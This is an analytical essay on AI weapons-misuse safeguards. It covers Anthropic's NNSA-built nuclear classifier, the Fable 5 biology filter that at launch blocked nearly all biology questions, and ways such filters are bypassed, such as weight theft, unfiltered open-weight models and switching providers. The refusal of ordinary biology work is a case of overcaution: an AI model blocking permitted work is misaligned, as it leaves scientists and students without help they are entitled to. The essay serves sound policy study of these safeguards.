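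The proposals don't settle how much biological data to restrict. NTI's Jaime Yassif calls it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range. The researcher Jaspreet Pannu says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk, so some companies voluntarily leave viral data out of training.

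Even if governments adopted these proposals, a company would still need rules for its filter. A data level applies to a whole dataset, but a dangerous answer might draw on a few facts from an open one. The proposals may do more to limit what future models learn, as nuclear secrecy already does. Because of secrecy since 1946, the public web presumably contains less detail about bomb design than it otherwise would. This makes a filter's misses less harmful, although it doesn't make the filter more accurate.

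### How secrecy gets in the way

Because of classification, the people who know most about nuclear weapons can tell a company only part of what it needs to build a filter. A company building a biology filter can ask almost any qualified scientist to label a passage, explain the label and debate it with a colleague. It can then publish its rules for other scientists to criticize. For a nuclear filter, even the label on a passage may reveal classified information. A biologist would therefore probably be easier to work with than a nuclear weapons expert who knew equally well what was dangerous.

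Classification also gives developers little help with ambiguous content, where they need it most. Reprocessing technology is presumptively unclassified, so a developer trying to distinguish a fuel chemist's questions from a proliferator's faces much the same problem as one filtering virology content. In both fields, a large and mostly open literature serves legitimate scientists but could also help someone do harm.

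Restricted Data is also an American category, and other governments may classify different nuclear information. A filter that followed US secrecy rules could block a legitimate question from a foreign engineer about something that is lawful to discuss in the engineer's own country but that the Energy Department considers Restricted Data. It could also miss a dangerous technique developed abroad that no American classification guide mentions. Biology's research rules are just as national, so this problem doesn't make biological filtering easier by comparison, but it does reduce the advantage that nuclear filter builders get from having a legal definition.

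Most of the help Anthropic received came from the NNSA's experts and their willingness to write a usable list. The government could assemble a similar group of biologists without making any biology secret, and their list could be more detailed because they would have fewer secrets to protect. But the NNSA has a head start of several decades, which would be hard to make up quickly.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

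Fable 5's launch on June 9, 2026 is the best-documented case of a broad biology filter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned the model's safeguards conservatively. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions.

A biologist would have been refused far more often than the average suggests. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35% of the tasks, and the evaluators said it had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". The Verge reportedly found that it answered questions about fission and fusion but not about mitochondria.

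Anthropic later confirmed that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Building a precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology, so the company chose to inconvenience biologists instead.

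In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, created new training data, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help health professionals with more of their clinical work.

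Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic considers these subjects dual-use and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To illustrate the difficulty, it notes that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

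Anthropic also described a "safety margin" of content that the filter blocks even though it is very likely harmless. The August update narrowed this margin. A student's question about mitochondria had presumably been inside it, while a virologist's question may be one that the company means to block. Both users might call this over-refusal. Applying the filter's rules more accurately would solve the student's problem, but the virologist would still need different rules or verified access.

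The 85% figure suggests how wide the margin was at launch. If the mix of questions stayed the same and the new filter flagged nothing that the old one had passed, about 85% of the original fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic now thinks its model can safely answer. The company has not published how many biology questions it tested or how many it flagged, so the figure is not a false-positive rate. It also has not published detection rates for the two versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened security.

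Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, reduced biology blocks by about another 40% compared with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but that they still block most biology research tasks. If Fable 5.1 blocked about as much as the August version of Fable 5, about nine fallbacks would remain for every hundred at launch. This estimate is rough because the comparisons involve different models and possibly different users.

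Anthropic has mostly relied on access controls for professional biologists. Its *Expanding support for scientists* describes work with the US government on a program that would let life scientists use Mythos-class models for research, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company has recently expanded its verification programs. So after several months of improvement, the filter alone still could not distinguish legitimate virologists from dangerous ones well enough for Anthropic to give both the same model.

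### Other reasons the nuclear case may be easier

Nuclear filters affect far fewer people than biological filters do. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare, whereas even a question about a sore throat involves biology. Suppose that out of a million conversations, 100,000 are about biology or health and 5,000 are about nuclear subjects. If a filter for each subject wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, it would interrupt about 1,000 conversations about biology or health and about 50 about nuclear subjects. The nuclear filter would attract far fewer complaints, even though it was no more accurate.

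The set of dangerous tasks also seems narrower in the nuclear field than in biology. Making a nuclear weapon requires special nuclear material and a working design, and few civilians need help with the design. Biology has many organisms and many ways of making them more harmful, and legitimate laboratories use much the same methods. Civilian and weapons work overlap in the nuclear fuel cycle too, but the overlap covers a smaller part of the field than it does in biology.

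Another reason is that nuclear material is hard to get, so someone who gets a useful answer still has to find it. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order are a partial equivalent in biology. Nextgov reports that in June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked US lawmakers to require those companies to screen orders and keep records. They warned that a lack of knowledge has kept biological weapons out of reach, and that AI could change that.

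Physical obstacles can affect a filter's false-positive rate because they change how cautious the company needs to be. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, h the expected harm from answering a harmful request, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking makes sense when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when

p > c / (c + h)

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the filter will block many more harmless questions. Because nuclear material is scarce, answering a harmful nuclear question is less likely to lead to a weapon. This lowers the expected harm of answering and would justify a higher threshold than for questions about equally destructive biological weapons.

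Fallback reduces c, the downside of blocking a request, because the user still gets an answer from a fairly capable model. This makes a broad filter easier to justify and may help explain why Anthropic was willing to block so much biology in Fable 5. A company is unlikely to have precise values for any of these quantities, but the formula shows how two filters equally good at recognizing danger could have very different false-positive rates.

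### Why Fable 5 doesn't settle the question

Fable 5 readily answered questions about fission, but it had no known blocking filter for nuclear subjects, and the nuclear filter that Anthropic built with the NNSA only monitors conversations. The answers therefore don't show that a filter had recognized the questions as harmless. A fair comparison of nuclear and biological filtering would need two blocking filters tuned with equal care, and Fable 5 apparently had only the biological one.

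Anthropic had also found a specific danger in the model's biological abilities and was in a hurry to release the model. If its tests had found a similar danger in nuclear engineering, it might have blocked nearly all nuclear questions at first, despite the decades of classification guides. With the August revision, fallbacks fell by about 85% within two months of launch, without any new system of biological secrecy. The government issued its research policy in those weeks, but Anthropic attributes the drop to its own rewritten rules and retraining. At least part of the original contrast between biological and nuclear questions therefore came from the company's choices.

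A comparison within the nuclear field, between enrichment and reprocessing, would be more informative. The two are similar gray zones, but the secrecy rules are stricter for enrichment technology. If classification makes filtering easier, a filter built with the NNSA's help should separate harmless from dangerous questions more accurately for enrichment than for reprocessing. If the limits on sharing information matter more, the filter should do worse on enrichment. Anthropic has not published results for either subject, but it could run this test if the NNSA helped it write questions of similar difficulty on both.

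## Does filtering nuclear answers make a weapon harder to obtain?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks Anthropic's nuclear filter may be pointless. She made her objection in Gault's article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (October 2025). As the AI Now Institute summarizes it, a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal, and the promise that it won't help anyone build a weapon is "security theater".

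Anthropic says in its announcement that models are becoming more capable and that it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. It doesn't claim that Claude could already help someone build a weapon. On this reasoning, the filter is a precaution, and a company has to start early because the work is slow. The NNSA's initial testing alone took a year.

### Does a model need secrets to be dangerous?

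Khlaaf's objection is strongest for detailed weapon design, much of which is secret. It is weaker for weapons material, because the government presumes that reprocessing technology is unclassified, so a model could help with reprocessing without any classified information. Models can also use information from outside their training data, since users can upload documents and many models can search the web.

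The Livermore physicists and Phillips also produced bomb designs on paper without access to secrets. A model trained on the same public literature might help someone else do so. But their work also suggests that refusals from Claude may only delay a determined person, since Phillips got that far as a student with a library in 1976.

It is less clear whether a model could work out unpublished results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) think it is becoming harder to defend the skeptical view that language models can't produce new science because they learn from existing science. They cite research in which models produced new proofs, chemical reaction mechanisms and algorithms. They also expect models' weapons-relevant skills to improve without anyone aiming for it, because companies train general-purpose models in mathematics, coding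 and science for ordinary customers.

These examples don't apply directly to weapons. A mathematician can check a proof on paper, but confirming how a material behaves in a nuclear explosion is much harder without test data, which governments keep secret. Even if a model derived the right answer, its user might have no way to know it was right. This would probably handicap a small group more than a state that can run its own experiments.

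Anthropic's position has its own weakness, because a company can always say that dangerous abilities are coming, and Anthropic names no result that would lead it to drop the filter. In a September 2026 remark listed on the AI Now Institute's *Related Press* page, Khlaaf said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. She was discussing predictions that AI will kill everyone, but the same standard seems fair for claims about the filter.

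A filter that flags requests without blocking them could be useful even if Khlaaf is right about what the model knows. Asking a chatbot for help with a bomb may reveal intent, whether or not the answer would have worked. The flag helps if the company acts on it, for example by closing the account or alerting the authorities.

### The government's results are secret

The NNSA tested Claude using classified knowledge, so its findings would be the best evidence on how much the model helps someone seeking a weapon, but they are secret. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it doesn't publish the results and runs no nuclear-risk tests of its own. The NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", so even the company doesn't see the details.

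Officials have explained why they run the tests but have not said what they found. Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator at the NNSA, told Axios in November 2024 that there was "a national security imperative" to check whether AI could generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. The agency's decision to help build a filter suggests that it takes the risk seriously. This is only weak evidence that the risk is large, since an agency responsible for nuclear security would probably take precautions against a small one too.

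The NNSA may stay silent about every result so that its silence about one model doesn't reveal a danger. Outsiders therefore can't treat its silence as evidence for either side.

The unclassified evidence is limited. OpenAI's tests of o1 and Gupta and colleagues' experiment with novices were fairly reassuring, but neither shows how much a current model would help an experienced engineer.

There appears to be no published trial comparing nuclear engineers with and without an AI model, as Anthropic has done with biologists. In its tests of Opus 4.6, the company divided 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology into two groups and gave them up to 20 hours to plan new biological procedures. The group that could use the model scored about twice as high as the group with only the internet, although the graders did not broadly consider any single plan likely to succeed. Researchers could run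 a similar trial with nuclear engineers on harmless stand-in tasks, such as finding faults in an unrelated chemical plant.

Records of misuse are another possible source of evidence. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (September 2026) describes a company report covering eight months of misuse, including attempts to use Claude to write software for designing conventional weapons. These cases are evidence that some users want help with weapons, but not that the nuclear filter has stopped anyone.

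### Material is scarcer than knowledge

A more general reason to doubt the filter's value is that a weapon needs weapons-usable special nuclear material, which no chatbot can supply. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) call getting enough of this material the most significant technological barrier to building a weapon. Their report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, draws on interviews with 32 experts.

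The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after a series of workshops with nuclear security specialists in 2025. It suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do. The forum represents AI companies, which would benefit if attention moved from their models to site security. But Shaw and colleagues, who had no such interest, agree about the main barrier.

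A simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Let m be the chance that a group obtains the material, and k the chance that it can turn the material into a working weapon. Its chance of success is then

m × k

Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material, and a model's help raises its chance of building a working weapon with that material from 10% to 20%. Its overall chance of success doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, even though getting the material is still the main obstacle. The scarcity of material keeps the absolute increase small, but knowledge still matters unless the group has no chance of getting the material.

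If the model also doubled m, the chance of success would rise to 1 in 2,500. A filter that blocked only questions about weapon design would bring it back to 1 in 5,000, still twice the original figure. Much therefore depends on whether AI can help people make or steal the material.

### States that could make their own

Many of the concerns experts shared with Shaw and colleagues about producing nuclear material were about enrichment. Several feared that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make secret enrichment easier. A model might pass on practical knowledge that people rarely write down, or help researchers avoid dead ends. A secret program also needs far less enrichment than a civilian power industry, so it could be smaller and harder to notice. But the experts also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons program. The report describes a range of expert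 opinion and does not claim a consensus.

Making material is also when a state is most likely to be caught. Allison and Herzog point out that enrichment and reprocessing need large facilities or give off detectable traces, while the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories. They treat proliferation as a race between tools that help a state hide a program and tools that help others find it. Their index of the balance at time t is

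RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is the strength of the tools that help proliferators and D is the strength of detection. P includes AI, 3D printing and simulation software. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so detectors begin well ahead. They assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, which would fit about ten technically advanced states with a 0.5% yearly chance each.

The table converts their results into the chance of at least one undetected weapons program in ten years. The middle column assumes that more states attempt a program once hiding one looks easy. The last column assumes three large, early improvements in detection.

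| How fast P doubles at first | Fixed rate of attempts | More attempts when hiding looks easy | Fixed rate, much better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 76% | 32% |

Allison and Herzog offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and chose several inputs because they seemed plausible. Their cap on P matters a great deal. They set it at 120 because even perfect design help can't remove the limits on how fast a plant can produce material. But ordinary detection reaches only 59 in their model, so proliferators can still get far ahead of it. Someone who thought scarce material was a harder limit would set the cap lower and find less danger.

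The model has no term for a filter, so a filter could help only by slowing the part of P's growth that comes from filtered AI. Allison and Herzog conclude that if P grows very fast, controls on enabling technology or efforts to reduce states' desire for weapons would achieve more than better detection. They mention export controls and limits on access to model weights, both of which restrict much more than individual answers.

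They also discuss an opposing view from the scholar Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programs, as they often have in the past. They reply that AI is different because it is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to use it. That is a reasonable answer about operating the software, but it is less convincing about running an enrichment plant, which also requires technicians, parts and years of reliable management.

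AI would probably help some states much more than others. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), AI could automate parts of weapons research that already have plenty of data, such as simulations of explosions and studies of how weapons age. Established nuclear powers hold most of that data, and they already have weapons. For technically advanced states without weapons, the main obstacle is that they haven't decided to build them, and a chatbot's refusal wouldn't affect that decision. A state with some money and few nuclear engineers may have the most to gain, because a model could stand in for experts the state can't hire.

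Anthropic has a separate danger threshold for roughly this case, substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs". In February 2026, it judged Opus 4.6 to be below that threshold. But the threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and the company's published tests were about biology, so the judgment is weak evidence about how much the model could help with nuclear weapons.

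AI could also make procurement easier. A state that can't make a part has to buy it, often through middlemen who disguise where it is going. But intelligence agencies also use pattern-recognition software to find suspicious purchases in trade and shipping records, and it is hard to say whether AI helps the buyers or the agencies more.

### Groups that would have to steal it

A group without a state's resources is unlikely to enrich uranium, so its most plausible route to a weapon is theft. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that AI could help such a group piece together public information about a nuclear site, plan an attack or deceive the staff. The civilian nuclear sector has long been open about safety and operations, which may have been less risky when people had to request documents and read them one by one.

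This help involves no nuclear secrets and very little nuclear science, so Khlaaf's objection doesn't apply to it. But a nuclear filter might miss it, because the filter's indicators concern weapons development and a question about alarms or staff rosters could be about any guarded building. The forum notes that it is difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful apart from threats to critical infrastructure. Safeguards against cyberattacks and attack planning may therefore do more to keep material away from terrorists than a filter that recognizes bomb physics.

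The workshop participants concentrated on the security of sites and material because assessing weapons development would have required classified information. They could explain why theft is difficult, but they did not measure how much a model would help a group that had already stolen material.

### Is a small benefit worth the refusals?

Even a tiny reduction in the chance of a nuclear explosion could justify some inconvenience. Suppose, for illustration, that an explosion in a city would do $1 trillion of harm and that each wrongful refusal costs a user $10 in lost time. A filter that cut the yearly chance of an explosion by one in ten million would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year, enough to justify 10,000 wrongful refusals. A reduction of one in a billion would justify only 100.

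No published evidence shows which of these reductions is closer to the truth. The drawbacks of filtering are easier to measure, because a company can count refusals and ask users what they lost.

A filter that only monitors avoids most of this trade-off. It uses some computing power and reviewers' time, and it reduces privacy somewhat. That seems reasonable for a precaution whose value is uncertain, provided the company doesn't present it as proof that its model is safe. The main harm of security theater is false reassurance, which can draw money and attention away from measures that work better.

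Blocking needs a stronger justification, which is harder to give because fissile material is scarce. A company can block help with weapon design without much harm to civilian users, but that help is useless to anyone who lacks the material. Blocking help with producing the material might do more good, particularly against a state, but it would also hinder fuel chemists and reactor engineers the most.

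If the NNSA found that a current model gave engineers substantial help with producing material, beyond what the published literature offers, a company would have good reason to block some gray-zone requests and accept more complaints. If trained engineers did no better with the model than with a library and a search engine, monitoring would be enough. The agency could publish such a general conclusion without revealing any physics, but it would have to publish alarming results as well as reassuring ones. A filter would also be less useful if the people it turned away got the same help elsewhere.

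## Which AI models have such a filter, and does it depend on one government agency?

Anthropic screens part of its Claude traffic with a filter based on the NNSA's risk indicators. It is unclear whether any other developer uses the indicators, and a person who can't get help from Claude can try another model. Anthropic also developed the filter in partnership with a single agency, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

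### The offer to other developers

When Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, it said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". It did not specify whether they would get the list of indicators, the filter itself or only a description of the method. Anthropic can describe its method to anyone, but the NNSA presumably decides who may have its list. A developer that received only the method would have to ask the agency for the list or write its own from unclassified knowledge.

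Anthropic named no other company that had adopted the indicators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published five months later, cites Anthropic's filter as an example of a safeguard and mentions no other company's. Neither source shows whether OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI or Mistral uses the indicators. A company might prefer not to announce a nuclear filter, or might have built one without the NNSA. OpenAI has published unclassified tests of some of its models' nuclear weapons knowledge, but those tests don't show whether it filters conversations. Each company could disclose whether it uses the NNSA's indicators without revealing what they are.

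Anthropic told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That may be true of the engineering, since a company that already filters for other weapons would mostly need new rules and training examples. But Anthropic also said the hardest part of its project was bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company. Each new company would have to do the same, unless the forum did it for all of them.

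The Frontier Model Forum's published nuclear research concerns dangers other than weapons development, which is the subject of Anthropic's indicators. Experts at the forum's 2025 workshops, held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, identified two worst outcomes: theft of material usable in a weapon, and sabotage that releases a great deal of radiation. The forum suggests that future work could include shared tests that use no sensitive or classified information. These would help companies that have no agreement with the NNSA, but they would miss anything only cleared experts know.

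### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic's system cards gave nuclear risk less prominence during 2026. An older card had a subsection on radiological and nuclear risks, and the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under one heading. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and its table of contents had no section on nuclear risk.

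A model reaches the first of these thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type. Anthropic could not turn the second into a nuclear threshold just by adding a word, because that threshold is based on expertise being the main barrier, whereas the main barrier to making a nuclear weapon is getting the material.

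The June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 uses the same two thresholds. In it, Anthropic (2026) describes filters that block harmful chemical and biological requests on all its recent frontier models, and new filters on Fable 5. The passage doesn't mention a nuclear filter. But it is about safeguards that block requests or send them to another model, so Anthropic may still be running a nuclear filter that only monitors part of the traffic.

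Nuclear weapons work could also fall under another of Anthropic's categories, which covers models that automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields of concern in this category. It concluded that neither Opus 4.8 nor Mythos 5 had reached that level, but its evidence for Mythos 5 came mainly from AI research, including comparisons with its own scientists and engineers. A model that can't match an AI researcher could still considerably help a team designing an enrichment plant.

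None of this shows that the NNSA stopped testing Claude. Anthropic had already left nuclear testing to the agency and published none of the results, so a shorter nuclear section, or none, would change little about what outsiders know.

### Models the filter doesn't cover

The NNSA wrote its list so that it could share it with Anthropic, an American company. Foreign developers may find the list harder to get. The agency might give it to Mistral, which is based in France, a nuclear-armed American ally. It is much less likely to give it to a developer in a rival state, since even an unclassified list would show what American experts look for.

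Other governments could write their own lists of indicators. France, Britain and China have weapons experts who could do for local developers what the NNSA did for Anthropic, and nuclear powers generally don't want more countries to get nuclear weapons. A country without weapons has fewer such experts, but its export-control officials and fuel chemists could still write useful indicators for the fuel cycle.

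Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because the filter is a separate program that the developer runs on its own servers. People who download a model and run it privately don't have to use a filter, and the developer can't monitor their conversations. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers could add a filter, and the forum or the NNSA could offer them the indicators too.

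A closed model can be run without its filter if someone steals the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example through theft, though it doesn't think such states are currently prioritizing this. The same theft would remove a nuclear filter, and states are the users most able to act on the answers.

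The effect of all these alternatives is easy to calculate. Suppose a company used its filter to block requests. Let d be the detection rate and s the share of blocked people who then get equally good help from another model. The share of people seeking harmful help who fail to get it is

d × (1 − s)

Once a filter is reasonably accurate, wider adoption by other developers would do more to stop misuse than further improvement. At the 94.8% detection rate from Anthropic's test, the filter would stop about 95% of people seeking weapons help if they had no alternatives, but only about 9.5% if nine in ten found the same help elsewhere. A perfect filter would raise the second figure only to 10%. If enough other developers added filters to cut the share who found help elsewhere from 90% to 80%, the figure would double to 19%.

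The value of s depends on the kind of help. It is close to 1 for anything an older open-weight model can explain. It may be close to 0 for a long engineering task that only the newest closed models can do, until open-weight models catch up. If that takes a year, a filter on the newest models delays access to that help by about a year.

A filter that only monitors gives users no reason to switch to another model, because they still get an answer and don't know that the filter flagged them. But if they switch for some other reason, Anthropic learns nothing.

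### Removing knowledge before training

Developers of open-weight models can instead remove sensitive material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a possible safeguard and cites work from the UK's AI Security Institute on filtering training data to make open-weight models resistant to tampering. This protection has the advantage of coming with the weights. A model's training to refuse comes with them too, but later training can weaken it, whereas a model that never learned the material would have to be taught it. The forum calls the approach promising but says its effectiveness is still an open research question.

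For nuclear subjects, filtering training data should work best on detailed weapon design. Few civilians need this material, so a developer can remove it broadly. Mistakes are also less harmful than in a filter on conversations. If the developer wrongly removes one textbook chapter, the model can learn the same physics from many others, but a wrongly blocked question leaves an engineer without an answer.

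The fuel cycle is harder to filter. Removing everything detailed about reprocessing would make the model less useful to every fuel chemist, and the developer could not make an exception for verified users, because the model would lack the knowledge they need. The developer might train two versions, but that would be expensive.

Cleared experts can't confirm which passages on the web contain leaked secrets, so the developer would have to remove whole subjects. The NNSA's indicators would also need some adaptation because they describe worrying conversations, which can reveal an intention that a technical document does not.

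Data filtering also can't stop users from supplying the missing material themselves. The forum mentions another option, which is for nuclear sites and regulators to put fewer sensitive details online. This would help against every model, including foreign ones, but only for information that isn't already widely available.

### The order of February 2026

The dispute that endangered the NNSA partnership was about military uses of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*). Defense Secretary Pete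 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that could keep military contractors from working with it.

The order also affected the Energy Department. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory that employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and at Lawrence Berkeley, another department laboratory.

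When the trade press asked the NNSA a week later what would happen, a spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The statement did not mention the filter.

Read literally, the order would have stopped only some of the joint work. NNSA staff can't red-team Claude without using it, but they could revise a list of indicators or check the labels on a set of invented prompts without using any Anthropic product. A cautious official might have stopped both kinds of work anyway, given how angry the president's announcement was.

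The courts then blocked much of the order. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that on March 26, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's two designations and the president's directive to agencies. On August 27, she permanently blocked that designation, along with Hegseth's instruction that defense contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law.

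The surviving designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defense contract work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the ruling does not directly bar it from working with Anthropic. The effect on the contractors that run the NNSA's laboratories is less certain. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that federal contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company's challenge to the ruling succeeds.

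Some civilian agencies went back to Claude. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services regained access after the March ruling, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*. In July, the Federal Communications Commission restarted a small pilot it had canceled in March, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, which relies on a $1 contract.

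The Energy Department does not appear to have announced the result of its review, and no one has said publicly whether the NNSA's work with Anthropic stopped, continued or resumed. The court rulings show only that it could have resumed. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that even the California judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. The NNSA could likewise let a voluntary partnership lapse without telling anyone.

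Harris and Cho say an executive order from June 2, 2026 directed the creation of a voluntary framework for government and industry to evaluate frontier models. If the NNSA tested every major developer's models under such a framework, this testing would depend less on its relations with any one company.

### Keeping the filter current

Anthropic could keep its filter running throughout the dispute because it already had the list and runs the filter on its own systems. A break with the NNSA would affect maintenance of the filter. The table gives a rough division of the work, based on how the two sides built the filter.

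| Task | What Anthropic can do alone | What it needs the NNSA for |
|---|---|---|
| Running the filter | All of it | Nothing |
| Covering new wording and languages | Generate new examples from the existing indicators | Occasional checks |
| Reducing false positives | Ask engineers and physicists about mistaken flags | Warning when a correction would let through something sensitive |
| Adding indicators for more capable models | Test the models with unclassified knowledge | Indicators that draw on classified knowledge |
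| Checking labels | Reuse prompts that the NNSA has already checked | Independent labels for new gray-zone prompts |

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it was still working with the NNSA on evaluating its models, but it didn't say who would revise the indicators or on what schedule.

Without outside checks, the filter would probably become looser over time. If it began blocking requests, annoyed users would tell Anthropic about false positives, but no one would complain about the harmful requests it missed. Each correction might be sensible by itself, yet many of them together could make the filter miss more harmful requests without anyone noticing. Anthropic could guard against this by setting aside the harmful prompts that the NNSA has already checked and rerunning them after every change. Those prompts must never be used to train the filter, and they would still become less useful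 as models gained new abilities.

Finding another agency to take over would be difficult. The Department of Energy's laboratories helped build the filter, but they belong to the same department as the current agency. The department also leads nuclear testing of AI models for the whole US government, so no other American agency is an obvious replacement. Britain might be able to help, since it has its own weapons experts and its AI Security Institute already tests Claude for other risks. But those experts would also have secrets to keep, and might not be free to share anything they had learned from the United States.

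The NNSA could also send its updates to the Frontier Model Forum instead of to individual companies. A dispute between the government and one member would then be less likely to cut the other members off from updates. If several members built filters from the same list, they could run the same invented prompts through every filter and ask outside experts to review any prompts on which the filters disagreed. This would reveal individual companies' mistakes, but not a subject missing from the shared list.
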